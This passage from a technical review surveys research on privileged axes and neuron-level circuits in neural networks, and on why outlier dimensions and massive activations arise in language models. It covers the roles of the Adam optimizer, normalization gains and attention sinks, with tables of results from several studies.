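Their first experiment resembles the retraining test by Godfrey and colleagues. They took a small image classifier with 92% accuracy and rotated the inputs to the first layer's activation function. They then froze that layer, retrained all the later ones, and repeated the procedure with the next layer. Retraining could not undo the rotations, and the error rose about as much as if the frozen layers had kept their initial random weights. The trained neurons thus compute something much more useful than random mixtures of them do.

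In the second experiment, Brown and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different starting weights, then paired each neuron in one network with a neuron in the other to maximize the total correlation between partners. Perfectly matching networks would score close to 1, but the score stayed well below that and hardly changed as the networks were made up to 32 times wider. Except in the narrowest networks, two untrained networks matched better than two trained ones. The team concluded that there is no unique basis that all networks find.

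Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, drew a more positive conclusion from almost the same measurement. If xᵢ and yⱼ are the responses of neurons i and j to a set of images, shifted to mean zero and scaled to length 1, their score is

$$s=\max_{P}\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,x_i\cdot y_j$$

The matrix P specifies how much of each neuron in one network to match with each neuron in the other. Partial matches make it possible to compare networks of different sizes. For networks of equal size, s is the average correlation under the best one-to-one matching.

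They then rotated one network's axes, as de Varda and colleagues later did with language models, but they did so in steps. The score fell steadily as the rotation increased, in both early and late layers, so the axes were not arbitrary. The score fell this way for image classifiers that differed only in their starting weights, for two architectures (ResNet20 and VGG16), and for networks trained on different sets of images.

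Brown and colleagues compare trained networks with a perfect match and with untrained networks, while Khosla and Williams compare them with rotated versions of themselves. The second comparison is a better test of whether axes are arbitrary, because untrained networks could match well for uninteresting reasons, such as most of their neurons responding to the brightness of an image. But a match that is better than chance can still be poor, as it was between the language models that de Varda and colleagues compared. The results suggest that separately trained networks have partly similar neurons, not the same set in a different order.

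*Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to brains. It reports that axes are consistent between individuals, between artificial networks, and between brain systems and networks trained on the same kind of input. It also reports practical advantages of these axes, including fewer active neurons and less wiring. The consistency across networks is hard to explain if the axes are arbitrary, but it could come from shared training data, the activation function, or both.

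In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested whether the shared axes improve performance. They trained 180 image classifiers, rewarding some for matching the axes of a reference network and others for avoiding them. For every layer they tested, the matching networks classified images more accurately, and the gap was larger in deeper layers. The result isn't decisive, because the matching score depends on the overall arrangement of the activation vectors as well as on the axes. A network rewarded for a low score may have lost a useful arrangement as well as useful axes. Training networks to match a rotated copy of the reference would separate the two explanations.

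### Small circuits of neurons in a language model

Most of this evidence comes from image networks. In language models, superposition has led many researchers to abandon neurons for SAEs. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that this switch was premature, partly because earlier comparisons looked for neurons in the wrong place.

They study *circuits*, small sets of components that account for a model's behaviour on a task. Their main task is subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The parent" it should do the reverse. The measure m is the difference between the model's scores for the two verbs. To test a circuit C, they set every component outside it to its average value and calculate

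$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{full model})-m(\varnothing)}$$

where ∅ means that every component is at its average. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the model's preference. They also do the opposite and set only the circuit's components to their averages. If the circuit is complete, the preference should then disappear.

Earlier work usually treated the coordinates of an MLP layer's output, the vector it adds to the residual stream, as the layer's "neurons". But the matrix W_out has already mixed the neurons in that output, and no activation function acts on its coordinates individually. Arora and colleagues instead used the values just before W_out, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller in Llama 3.1 8B. Having fewer coordinates can't explain the reduction, because each layer has 14,336 neurons but only 4,096 output coordinates.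 Arora and colleagues attribute it to the privileged basis that the activation function creates.

They also changed how they choose the circuit's neurons. The model has about 459,000 MLP neurons, so setting each one to its average in turn to measure its effect would take too much computation. Researchers instead estimate the effect by multiplying the slope of m with respect to the neuron's value by the change in that value between a sentence and its counterpart with the other verb. This estimate can be inaccurate where m curves. They first used *integrated gradients*, which averages the slope over several intermediate values, ten in their case. They then switched to *RelP*, which treats each nonlinear operation as linear for the given input.

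For example, Llama's activation function, SiLU, multiplies x by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on x. For x = 2, the factor is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. The true slope at this point is 1.09, and multiplying it by x would give 2.18, more than the actual output. RelP holds the factor fixed at 0.88, so that slope times input gives exactly 1.76. It also holds attention weights and the divisor in RMSNorm fixed, and it halves the slope wherever the network multiplies two variable numbers, to avoid counting the same effect twice. These changes affect only the estimate, since the tests of the circuits use the original model.

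With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits made of SAE directions. With RelP, about 200 neurons (counting a neuron once for each token at which the circuit uses it) were enough for almost perfect faithfulness and completeness, as good as the SAEs at a similar size. The SAEs had eight times as many directions as the vectors they were trained on had dimensions. Unlike SAEs, neurons need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error.

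The experiment supports partial alignment, in which a feature involves few neurons, much more than it supports one feature per neuron. Small circuits would be surprising if the relevant features pointed in random directions, since each feature would then involve thousands of neurons. But the test sentences follow a few fixed templates. A neuron that responds to plural subjects and also to several unrelated things would appear to respond only to plural subjects, because the unrelated things never occur in these sentences.

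A second experiment suggests what some individual neurons do. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with a large estimated effect on the answer, and selected 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed meaningful. These fell into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state. Across 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron often made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

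The descriptions match these roles only loosely. One of the two neurons in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words that end in "un". Selecting neurons by hand also favours those that are easy to interpret. For the agreement task, preserving just over 80% of the behaviour took around 100,000 connections between neurons. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to understand easily.

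### Training for alignment

Arora and colleagues looked for sparse circuits in a model that was not trained to have them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero during training, so that each neuron has only a few connections.

Spreading a feature across many neurons therefore uses up more of the allowed connections. If a feature involves 100 neurons, every later neuron that responds to it needs up to 100 connections, but if the feature has its own neuron, one connection is enough. The same constraint makes the coordinates of the residual stream special, although no activation function acts on them. Suppose a neuron reads the stream with the weights (2, 0). After the rotation Q from the earlier examples, the weights are (1.2, −1.6), so the neuron needs two connections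 instead of one. The rotated network computes the same function, but it no longer satisfies the limit on connections.

Gao and colleagues removed everything a model didn't need for simple, hand-made tasks. The circuits that remained often contained neurons and residual-stream coordinates that corresponded to recognizable concepts, with few connections between them. But sparser weights made the models less capable. Larger models offered a better trade-off between capability and interpretability, though the researchers struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

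## Why do some residual-stream coordinates become outliers?

Gao and colleagues deliberately made the coordinates of the residual stream special by limiting the number of connections. In ordinary language models, a few coordinates become special without anyone intending it. These outlier dimensions have far larger values than the others on most tokens.

Tim Dettmers and colleagues drew attention to these outliers in *LLM.int8()* (2022), because they make it difficult to run language models with 8-bit numbers. A simple way to store a vector in 8 bits is to divide the range from zero to the largest absolute value into 127 equal steps and round every coordinate to the nearest step. If the largest absolute value is 6.35, the steps are 0.05 apart, but a single outlier of 127 widens them to 1, and any value smaller than 0.5 in magnitude becomes zero. In large models, Dettmers and colleagues found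 outliers either in most layers or in none. They examined models with up to 13 billion parameters from three different training frameworks to rule out a software bug.

A 2023 study of privileged bases by Elhage and colleagues set out to explain why these outliers lie along the stored axes. A very strong feature in a random direction would raise all the coordinates somewhat instead of raising one enormously. If the 1,280 coordinates of their model were Gaussian, the largest would typically be about 3.5 times the standard deviation, but the outliers that Dettmers reported were up to 20 times larger than any other coordinate. Rotating the stream and its weights together gives an equivalent network without such coordinates, so something must make training produce the version that has them.

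### Why random directions give a kurtosis of 3

Counting outliers requires an arbitrary threshold, which is why Elhage and colleagues turned to coordinate kurtosis, which should be near 3 if features lie along random directions. To see why the strengths of the features make no difference, write fᵢ for the strength of feature i and wᵢⱼ for coordinate j of its direction. In a high-dimensional space, the wᵢⱼ behave almost exactly like independent Gaussian draws with variance 1/d, so coordinate j of the activation vector is Gaussian too:

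$$h_j=\sum_i f_i\,w_{ij},\qquad \text{variance}=\frac1d\sum_i f_i^2$$

The variance is the same for every j, so the d coordinates look like d draws from a single Gaussian, with a kurtosis of about 3. The strengths fᵢ affect only the width of this Gaussian, and kurtosis does not depend on width. Even one extremely strong feature would leave the kurtosis at about 3, as long as its direction was random.

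A kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule out features aligned with the axes, because features with Gaussian strengths would also give a kurtosis of 3 if each had its own axis. Alignment would be detectable if the features were sparse. For example, if each aligned feature is active on 1% of inputs, with a Gaussian strength when it is active, the kurtosis in a wide layer is about 3/0.01 = 300. Elhage and colleagues expect many features to be sparse, but this is an assumption.

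Kurtosis also has a maximum of about d, reached when a vector has a single nonzero coordinate, so wider models can have higher values. Some studies report *excess kurtosis*, which subtracts 3 so that a Gaussian scores 0. The figures below have the 3 added back.

### Ruling out LayerNorm and rounding

Elhage and colleagues used a 200-million-parameter model and counted any value above 6 or below −6 as an outlier, as Dettmers had. In a test batch of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens each, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer produced at least one outlier.

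The researchers concluded that LayerNorm's dependence on the axes was not causing the outliers. LayerNorm depends on the axes because it subtracts the mean and applies a separate gain to each coordinate. To test whether this caused the outliers, they trained another model with a normalization that does neither and has only one learned scale for the whole vector. The new model performed just as well, and its activations had tails at least as heavy.

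Rounding error was the next possible cause. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a small number loses digits when it is added to a large one. Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had speculated that networks therefore benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. If a trained model relied on this separation, rotating it should raise its loss, but the loss barely changed.

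Rounding could still have mattered during training. To test this, Elhage and colleagues trained two models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. In the "shared rotation" model, every layer applied the same rotation when reading from the stream and reversed it when writing. In the "independent rotations" model, every read and every write had its own rotation. Neither change limits what the model can compute, because the neighbouring weight matrices can learn to undo the rotations. After about a billion tokens, both models had practically the same loss as the original.

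The kurtosis of the residual stream was now almost exactly 3 in both models. But in the shared-rotation model, the vectors that entered the MLP layers after the rotation had tails about as heavy as in the original model. The outliers had moved to the basis in which the layers compute and in which their weights are stored. In the independent-rotations model, the vectors entering the MLP layers had only slightly heavy tails, mostly in early layers. Apparently a single layer has only a small effect, and large outliers arise when all the layers favour the same axes.

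These results count against the rounding hypothesis because large and small features are added together in the stream, yet the kurtosis there was 3. That left the Adam optimizer as the strongest candidate, though Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that some unidentified mechanism might still be involved.

### How Adam depends on the axes

Plain gradient descent has no preference for any basis. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, give a short proof. Let f be the error as a function of the weights w, and let R be a rotation of the weights. In rotated coordinates the weights are Rw and the gradient is R∇f(w), so one step with the step size η gives

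$$Rw-\eta R\,\nabla f(w)=R\big(w-\eta\nabla f(w)\big)$$

This is the ordinary step, rotated. Adam already fails this test on its first step, as the example with the gradient (3, 4) showed. Over many steps the difference can be much larger. Suppose that a model has two weights and that the gradients of successive batches alternate between (10, 0.1) and (−10, 0.1). The gradient of the first weight is pure noise, while that of the second is small but steady. Ignoring some details, Adam divides each weight's average gradient by its root mean square:

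| | Stored basis | After a 45-degree rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating gradients | (10, 0.1) and (−10, 0.1) | (7.14, −7.00) and (−7.00, 7.14) |
| Average gradient | (0, 0.1) | (0.07, 0.07) |
| Root mean square of each coordinate | (10, 0.1) | (7.07, 7.07) |
| Adam's step, in units of the step size | (0, 1) | (0.01, 0.01) |

On average, gradient descent moves by 0.1 in the same direction in both bases. Adam also moves in that direction, but its step has length 1 in the stored basis and only 0.014 in the rotated one. Adam makes fast progress on a weak, steady signal that lies on its own coordinate, and hardly any if the signal shares its coordinates with noise.

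This could be why training with Adam produces structure along the axes, though nobody has traced the outliers to it. Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues (2026) note in *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* that rescaling each weight separately, as Adam does, helps most when the directions in which the error curves most and least lie close to the axes. They found that after training these directions were closer to the axes than random ones would be.

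Maes and colleagues measured how much Adam's performance depends on the basis in which the weights are stored. They rotated the gradients, let Adam compute its step in the rotated space, and rotated the step back. With a random rotation of all the weights together, a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters trained 16% more slowly, and a small image transformer 96% more slowly. Rotations computed from the gradients made GPT-2 train faster than it did without rotation, so the stored basis is not the best one for Adam.

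Only some changes of basis affect Adam. Reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs makes no difference, because Adam applies the same rule to every weight and ignores the gradient's sign when it estimates the gradient's typical size. In a small matrix-fitting task, *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) found that these changes left Adam's solution the same up to rounding, while a general rotation changed the fitted matrix by about a third of its size. Neither kind of change affected gradient descent. Rotation did not make Adam's solutions systematically better or worse at the task.

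### Training with other optimizers

If Adam causes the outliers, they should disappear with an optimizer that doesn't depend on the axes. *S2D* (2026), a paper on low-precision models, cites a comparison in which the kurtosis of models trained with Adam rose above 103, while that of models trained with SGD stayed much lower. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *From Attention to Activation*, tried four optimizers on a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters:

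| Optimizer | Divides by each weight's typical gradient | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Yes | 140 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | Yes | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | No | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD | No | 3.2 | 33.4 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. RMSProp scales each weight's step as Adam does but doesn't average the gradients over time, while momentum does the averaging without the scaling. Only the models trained with scaling developed outliers. The model trained with momentum had a kurtosis of only 5, even though it predicted text slightly better than the one trained with Adam, so poor training doesn't seem to explain its lack of outliers. It might explain their absence from the plain SGD model, which was much worse. Kaul and colleagues had to train the SGD models eight times as long.

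They then built an optimizer, OrthoAdam, that keeps Adam's scaling but applies it in a different basis. It multiplies the gradient g of each block of weights by a fixed random orthogonal matrix Q, computes Adam's step from the result, and converts the step back:

$$\text{step}=-\eta\,Q^{\top}\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\varepsilon}$$

Here m̂ and v̂ are the running averages of Qg and of its squared coordinates, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The kurtosis fell from 140 to 3.0, and the perplexity was 26.8, almost the same as Adam's. This is better evidence than the SGD runs that Adam's choice of basis causes the outliers, because the training was otherwise so similar.

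Kaul and colleagues advertise a much larger drop, from 1,657 to 3.1, in a model with 1.4 billion parameters. That figure is for the first token of the text only, where the most extreme values occur. On the other tokens, the kurtosis fell from 352 to 3.0. In both cases they had changed the attention layers as well as the optimizer. The standard softmax function makes each head's attention weights add up to 1, so a head that finds nothing relevant still has to attend to something, and it usually picks the first token. Their *softmax-1* adds 1 to the denominator, which allows all the weights to be small:

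$$\text{softmax-1}(x)_i=\frac{e^{x_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

In a 130-million-parameter GPT-2, OrthoAdam alone reduced the kurtosis from 142 to 20 on later tokens, but only from 515 to 446 on the first. Softmax-1 alone reduced it to 175 on the first token but did not reduce it on later tokens. With both, it was about 10 on the first token and 7 on later tokens. In a Llama 2 model of similar size, OrthoAdam alone made practically no difference on any token, but with softmax-1 it reduced the kurtosis on later tokens from 170 to 7.

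Softmax is applied across tokens and doesn't depend on the stream's coordinates, so it can encourage large values but can't determine which axis they lie on. The outliers that survived OrthoAdam in the Llama model therefore suggest that something else in training still depended on the axes.

### Normalization gains as a second cause

All the kurtosis figures in the table of optimizers come from models whose normalization had a single scale, like the one that Elhage and colleagues tried in place of LayerNorm. Most language models have a separate gain for each coordinate. Kaul and colleagues also trained models with separate gains, keeping softmax-1 in all of them:

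| Normalization | Kurtosis with Adam | Kurtosis with OrthoAdam |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm, one gain per coordinate | 245 | 188 |
| RMSNorm, one gain per coordinate | 230 | 381 |
| RMSNorm, a single scale | 140 | 3.0 |

Adam and the separate gains each appear to be enough to produce outliers. Replacing only Adam leaves large outliers, as does removing only the gains. Only the model with both changes has a kurtosis of 3.

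This weakens the argument by elimination. Elhage and colleagues removed the gains, saw that the outliers remained, and ruled out normalization as the cause. The experiment shows that outliers can arise without separate gains. But if the gains and some other cause are each sufficient to produce outliers, removing the gains would change little, so the experiment can't rule them out as a cause.

A symmetry argument explains why both must be removed. Suppose that the initial weights, the network and every training step work the same way in every rotated basis. Then training is as likely to produce any rotated version of a network as the original, and the average kurtosis must be close to 3. A higher value means that something broke the symmetry, and a single break may be enough to raise it.

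It may seem odd that the gains can break it, since one can multiply them into the next weight matrix and then rotate the network freely. But that is possible only once training is over. During training, the gains and the weights are separate numbers, and gradient descent treats them differently from their product. Suppose that a coordinate has the gain g and that one neuron reads it with the weight w, so that the effective weight is gw. If G is the gradient with respect to the effective weight, a small step changes w by −ηgG and g by −ηwG, so the product changes by approximately

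$$-\eta\,(g^2+w^2)\,G$$

The factor in brackets is 2 when g = w = 1 and 8 when g = w = 2. A coordinate with a large gain and large weights therefore learns faster, so a small early difference could grow until the coordinate becomes an outlier. The experiments don't test this explanation.

### Removing every source at a larger scale

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, tried to remove all the sources of outliers at once, in a model with 1.4 billion parameters. In place of Adam they used *Muon*, an optimizer that treats each weight matrix as a whole. Any gradient matrix G can be written as UΣVᵀ, where the columns of U and V are perpendicular directions of length 1 and the diagonal matrix Σ gives the strength of the gradient along each. Muon sets all these strengths to approximately 1 and steps along UVᵀ. Like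 Adam, it enlarges the weak parts of the gradient, but it can do this in any direction. If one rotates the stream, the gradient of a matrix that writes to it becomes

$$QG=(QU)\,\Sigma V^{\top}$$

and Muon steps along QUVᵀ, the rotated version of its original step.

Muon is slow on the very large embedding matrix, so Park and colleagues normally trained that matrix with Adam. Each token's embedding goes directly into the stream, so Adam could again favour particular axes there. To prevent this, they placed a learned matrix, the *embedding projection*, between the embeddings and the stream, and another before the final matrix. The first starts as an orthogonal matrix, so Adam works in a different basis from the stream, much as in the shared-rotation experiment. After training, the neighbouring matrices can absorb both projections. The remaining change was a normalization with a single scale.

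They trained six versions on 100 billion tokens each. The scores are averages over ten benchmarks, first at the normal 16-bit precision and then with weights, activations and stored keys and values all reduced to 4 bits:

| Optimizer for most weights | Optimizer for embeddings | Single-scale normalization | Embedding projection | Kurtosis | Score, 16-bit | Score, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
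| Adam | Adam | No | No | 1,821.56 | 41.5 | 26.8 |
| Muon | Muon | No | No | 364.35 | 41.0 | 26.3 |
| Muon | Adam | No | No | 1,578.12 | 41.5 | 29.0 |
| Muon | Adam | Yes | No | 69.69 | 41.8 | 36.4 |
| Muon | Adam | No | Yes | 706.23 | 40.0 | 30.4 |
| Muon | Adam | Yes | Yes | 3.04 | 41.4 | 37.5 |

Replacing Adam everywhere except in the embeddings lowered the kurtosis by only 13%. Replacing it there too lowered the kurtosis to 364, still far above 3. With Adam on the embeddings, the single-scale normalization made a much bigger difference than the projection, but both were needed to reach 3.04. Park and colleagues infer that outliers spread through the whole network once they form anywhere in it. They also trained the version with both changes on a trillion tokens, and it stayed free of outliers.

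The study lacks two runs that would help separate the causes. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) says of this study that the optimizer's contribution "must be separated from the architecture changes", and a run combining Adam with both of the other changes would help do that. The second run would use Muon for all parameters and single-scale normalization. By the symmetry argument, its kurtosis should be close to 3 without an embedding projection.

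*S2D* still attributes the size of outliers to a bias toward the stored basis in AdamW, a common variant of Adam. The experiments support the weaker claim that Adam is sufficient to produce outliers but not necessary. Elhage and colleagues and Kaul and colleagues found outliers in models trained with Adam, even with single-scale normalization. Outliers also appeared with other optimizers when each coordinate had its own gain, with a kurtosis of 381 for OrthoAdam and 364 for Muon. In the recipes that prevented outliers, nothing in training depends on the stream's axes.

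### Where the large values come from

An optimizer that favours the axes explains why a large component of the activation vector would lie along one of them, but not why the vector has such a large component. Normalization may help explain that, in a way that has nothing to do with the axes.

He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, compared several kinds of normalization in models trained with Adam. Outliers appeared with all of them, even with an RMSNorm that had no learned gains at all. They then removed the normalization layers, scaled down what each layer adds to the stream, and used another method to keep attention scores under control. In a model with 7 billion parameters, this reduced the peak kurtosis from over 600 to under 10 without raising the loss. (He and colleagues compute kurtosis from the typical size of each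 coordinate over many inputs. Their measure is 1 when all coordinates are equally large, and one can't convert it to the convention used above.)

RMSNorm without gains treats all rotated bases alike, so it can't single out an axis. It can still affect how large the outliers become. He and colleagues connect this to how similar the activation vectors of different inputs are. Layers in which all the inputs had nearly the same activation vector tended to be the ones with the highest kurtosis. They derive an identity that relates the two quantities, and a case with two inputs and two dimensions shows what it allows:

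| Activation vectors of the two inputs | Dot product between the inputs | Kurtosis as He and colleagues define it |
|---|---|---|
| (1.41, 0) and (1.41, 0) | 2 | 2, the maximum |
| (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 2 | 1, the minimum |

A 45-degree rotation turns one row into the other, so the inputs are equally similar in both. A large component shared by all inputs can produce an outlier, but only if it lies near an axis. He et al. therefore attribute the most extreme outliers to the combination of normalization layers and Adam-like optimizers.

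Their optimizer experiments fit this explanation. SOAP, which runs Adam in a rotated basis computed from the gradients, reduced kurtosis from 61 to 5 in a 125-million-parameter model with ordinary LayerNorm, and from 12 to 1.2 without the normalization layers. The LayerNorm model still had a gain for each coordinate, so gains don't always lead to outliers as large as those Kaul and colleagues and Park and colleagues found. Lowering the learning rate also reduced the outliers. So did increasing the constant ε in Adam's denominator, the part of Adam that makes the step sizes of different weights more alike.

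Liang, Shao and colleagues (2025) offer a rival explanation in *TWEO*, that outliers result mechanically from how the trained weights line up with each other. The outliers they study are values above 1,000. A trained Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters produced such values both on ordinary text and on random noise, while an untrained copy produced no value above 10 on the same text. They conclude that the outliers come from the weights and not from special properties of the input, such as very frequent tokens. The noise test shows that the trained model needs no meaningful text to produce outliers, but it doesn't rule out a role for the training text, because the model learned its weights from that text.

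To see how the weights do it, ignore the activation function of an MLP layer. The layer multiplies its input x by a matrix A, and coordinate k of the output is the dot product of the result with a row w of the output matrix. If one breaks A down into directions and strengths, as Muon does with the gradient, the output becomes a sum of products:

$$y_k=w\cdot(Ax)=\sum_i s_i\,(w\cdot u_i)\,(v_i\cdot x)$$

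Here uᵢ and vᵢ are the output and input directions of A, and sᵢ is how strongly A connects them. A term is very large if sᵢ is large, w points along uᵢ, and x points along vᵢ. Liang and colleagues checked this in an image transformer, at the first layer with an extreme outlier. The leading term alone was 18.19 × (−9.18) × (−5.62), or about 938. With the GELU activation function included, the prediction was 884, and the actual value was 880.

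The calculation shows how three moderately large numbers combine into a huge one, but not why w, which belongs to one of the stored axes, came to point along uᵢ. Rotating the network would preserve the value of 880 along the rotated direction, but no single coordinate would show it. The alignment of the weights could therefore explain why the value is so large, while Adam's influence could explain why it appears in a single coordinate. Liang and colleagues also list the optimization algorithm among the causes.

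Their remedy is to add a penalty to the training error, proportional to the average of (|a|/3)⁴ over all the values a that the transformer's blocks output. In a GPT-2 model with about 1.6 billion parameters, the largest value during training fell from 32,889 to 19, and the perplexity improved from 13.8 to 12.4. The fourth power makes the penalty depend on the axes. The vectors (10, 0) and (7.07, 7.07) are equally long, but the first incurs twice the penalty, so a network can lower the penalty just by turning a large vector away from the axes. The vectors in this model must also have become much shorter, because a vector of length 32,889 spread evenly over its 1,600 coordinates would still have values of about 820. The penalty acts against both the size of outliers and their alignment with the axes, whatever caused them.

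## Do outliers and anisotropy pick out features?

A direction can be statistically privileged without being a feature. For example, a coordinate that equalled 50 on every token would stand out in any plot of the activations but carry no information about the text. To be a feature, a direction must vary with some property of the input, and the network must use that variation. The most noticeable irregularities in language models are outliers and *anisotropy* (the uneven spread of activation vectors over directions). Showing that they exist is easier than showing that they represent anything.

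### Large values at a few tokens

An outlier dimension is large on most tokens. A *massive activation* is a much more extreme value that occurs in a few coordinates at only a few tokens, typically the first. A common criterion counts a value as massive if it exceeds 100 and is more than 1,000 times the median size of the coordinates in the same activation vector. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) found such values in 20 of 24 recent open-model checkpoints. The largest activation ranged from the hundreds in Qwen3.5 models to about 700,000 in Gemma 3 27B.

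Massive activations depend much more on a token's position than on its identity. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, placed every vocabulary item at the start of a text in seven Llama and Qwen models. More than 98% of the items produced massive activations there, but they rarely did later in a text. The first token can attend only to itself, so an attention layer applies the same linear map to it in every text. In the early layers, this map turns the token's vector towards a direction that an MLP layer then amplifies into massive activations. Layers near the end of the network cancel these by adding values of the opposite sign. Periods and line breaks can set off the same process.

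When nothing is relevant to a head, its attention goes to these tokens, which researchers call *attention sinks*. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in their survey, *Attention Sink in Transformers*, that sink tokens consistently carry little information.

A massive activation therefore marks a property of the input, roughly that the token is the first one or a delimiter, and the network uses it. But even here, the stored axes aren't the right units. Sun and colleagues observed that the affected coordinates become large together, in almost fixed ratios. If two coordinates always take the values 2,000 and 1,000, everything they convey lies along the single direction (0.89, 0.45), which is neither axis.

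### Large values on most tokens

Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, looked for a function of the outlier dimensions in the last layer of eight language models. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its median value over 50,000 text fragments was among the most extreme 1% of all values in the layer. Each model had between 4 and 38 of them, out of several thousand coordinates. They then tested how well the model predicted the next token after setting either the outliers or everything else to zero. Four of the models show the range of results:

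| Model | Outliers | Accuracy, whole vector | Accuracy without outliers | Accuracy with only outliers | Different tokens predicted, whole vector | Different tokens predicted, without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 4.7% | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 7.4% | 8,317 | 13,320 |
| OPT 13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 0.0% | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| Stable LM 12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 0.0% | 8,029 | 1,821 |

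Removing as many random coordinates as there are outliers never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%. When only its 36 outliers were kept, Pythia predicted 195 different tokens, most often "the". Macocco and colleagues conclude that outliers push the model towards frequent words, which is a sensible default. Five of the eight models fit this well. OPT and Gemma perform almost as well without their outliers, and removing them from Stable LM makes its predictions less varied instead of more.

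A default isn't obviously a feature, because if an outlier had exactly the same value on every input, the final matrix would only use it to add a fixed amount, positive or negative, to each token's score, and a bias could replace it. But the outliers in Pythia are not quite constant. Many of them correlate with how common the predicted word is, so together they may represent something like "a common word comes next". Even so, this property is spread over dozens of coordinates instead of having its own axis.

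### Outliers as a volume control

In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose a different explanation, which covers outlier dimensions throughout the network. They suggest that a large coordinate serves to rescale the others. Suppose a layer reads the vector (1, 1, 1, 1) through RMSNorm. With gains of 1, the vector is unchanged because its root mean square is 1. If the fourth coordinate rises to 9, the root mean square becomes 4.58, and normalization shrinks the other three coordinates to 0.22. The fourth is still 1.96, but a gain of 0.006 on that coordinate then reduces it to 0.01.

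In general, if r is the outlier's share of the vector's length and ε is the ratio of its gain to the largest gain, then

$$\mathrm{RMS}(\text{output})\le g_{\max}\sqrt{1-r^2+\varepsilon^2r^2}$$

so when ε is small, a larger outlier lowers the ceiling on everything the layer reads. Qiu and colleagues found gains that fit this pattern. Most were close to 1, but those of outlier coordinates were sometimes as small as 0.006. In a model with 24 billion parameters, coordinate 304 was the outlier, and it was also the one whose gain was consistently far from 1, falling as low as 0.004.

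To test whether models need this rescaling, they trained versions of a model with 2 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens each:

| Version | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Dynamic Tanh instead of RMSNorm | 73 | 2.216 |
| Stream values clipped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Stream values clipped at 100 | – | Training diverged |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
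| Gated attention, stream values clipped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated attention and gated RMSNorm | 430 | 1.951 |

*Dynamic Tanh* applies a tanh to each coordinate separately, so a large coordinate can't affect the others. The outliers vanished, but the loss was much higher (the paper gives the gap as 0.259, though the two losses differ by 0.252). *Gated attention* multiplies the attention output by learned factors that depend on the input, so the model can reduce a head's output without a sink. A similar gate after RMSNorm can rescale its output directly. With both gates, the largest activation was 430 and the loss was slightly lower than the standard model's, which is what we would expect if outliers were a makeshift way of rescaling.

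The clipping results are weaker evidence about outlier dimensions than they seem, because clipping at 100 also removes massive activations. Once gated attention had made massive activations mostly unnecessary, clipping at 10 no longer made training diverge and raised the loss by only 0.003. So the divergence happened mainly because clipping removed massive activations that attention needed.

Sun and colleagues also tried Dynamic Tanh, in a model with 7 billion parameters. The largest activation fell from 3,818 to 153, but perplexity barely changed, at 10.0 against 10.1 for the standard model. A loss gap of 0.25 would have raised perplexity by almost 30%. The learning rate may explain the disagreement. Qiu and colleagues trained their standard model at a rate about 14 times higher. Dynamic Tanh diverged at that rate, so they had to lower the rate for that model. Rescaling by outliers may therefore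 be useful mainly for training at high learning rates. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why networks need it.

*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) favours the view that massive activations have a function. In its experiments, models with 160 and 290 million parameters had a separate, protected channel for their answers, and they rebuilt the first-token outlier inside that channel. But this shows only that the models return to the same solution under that design. Sun and colleagues trained equally good models with much smaller activation values.

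### Why the large value lies on an axis

Qiu and colleagues write that they still used Adam, although their description of the setup doesn't name the optimizer. So their gates made outliers much smaller without replacing the optimizer that other researchers blame for them. The two explanations are compatible because rescaling explains why a large value is useful, while the optimizer experiments concern why it falls on a single coordinate.

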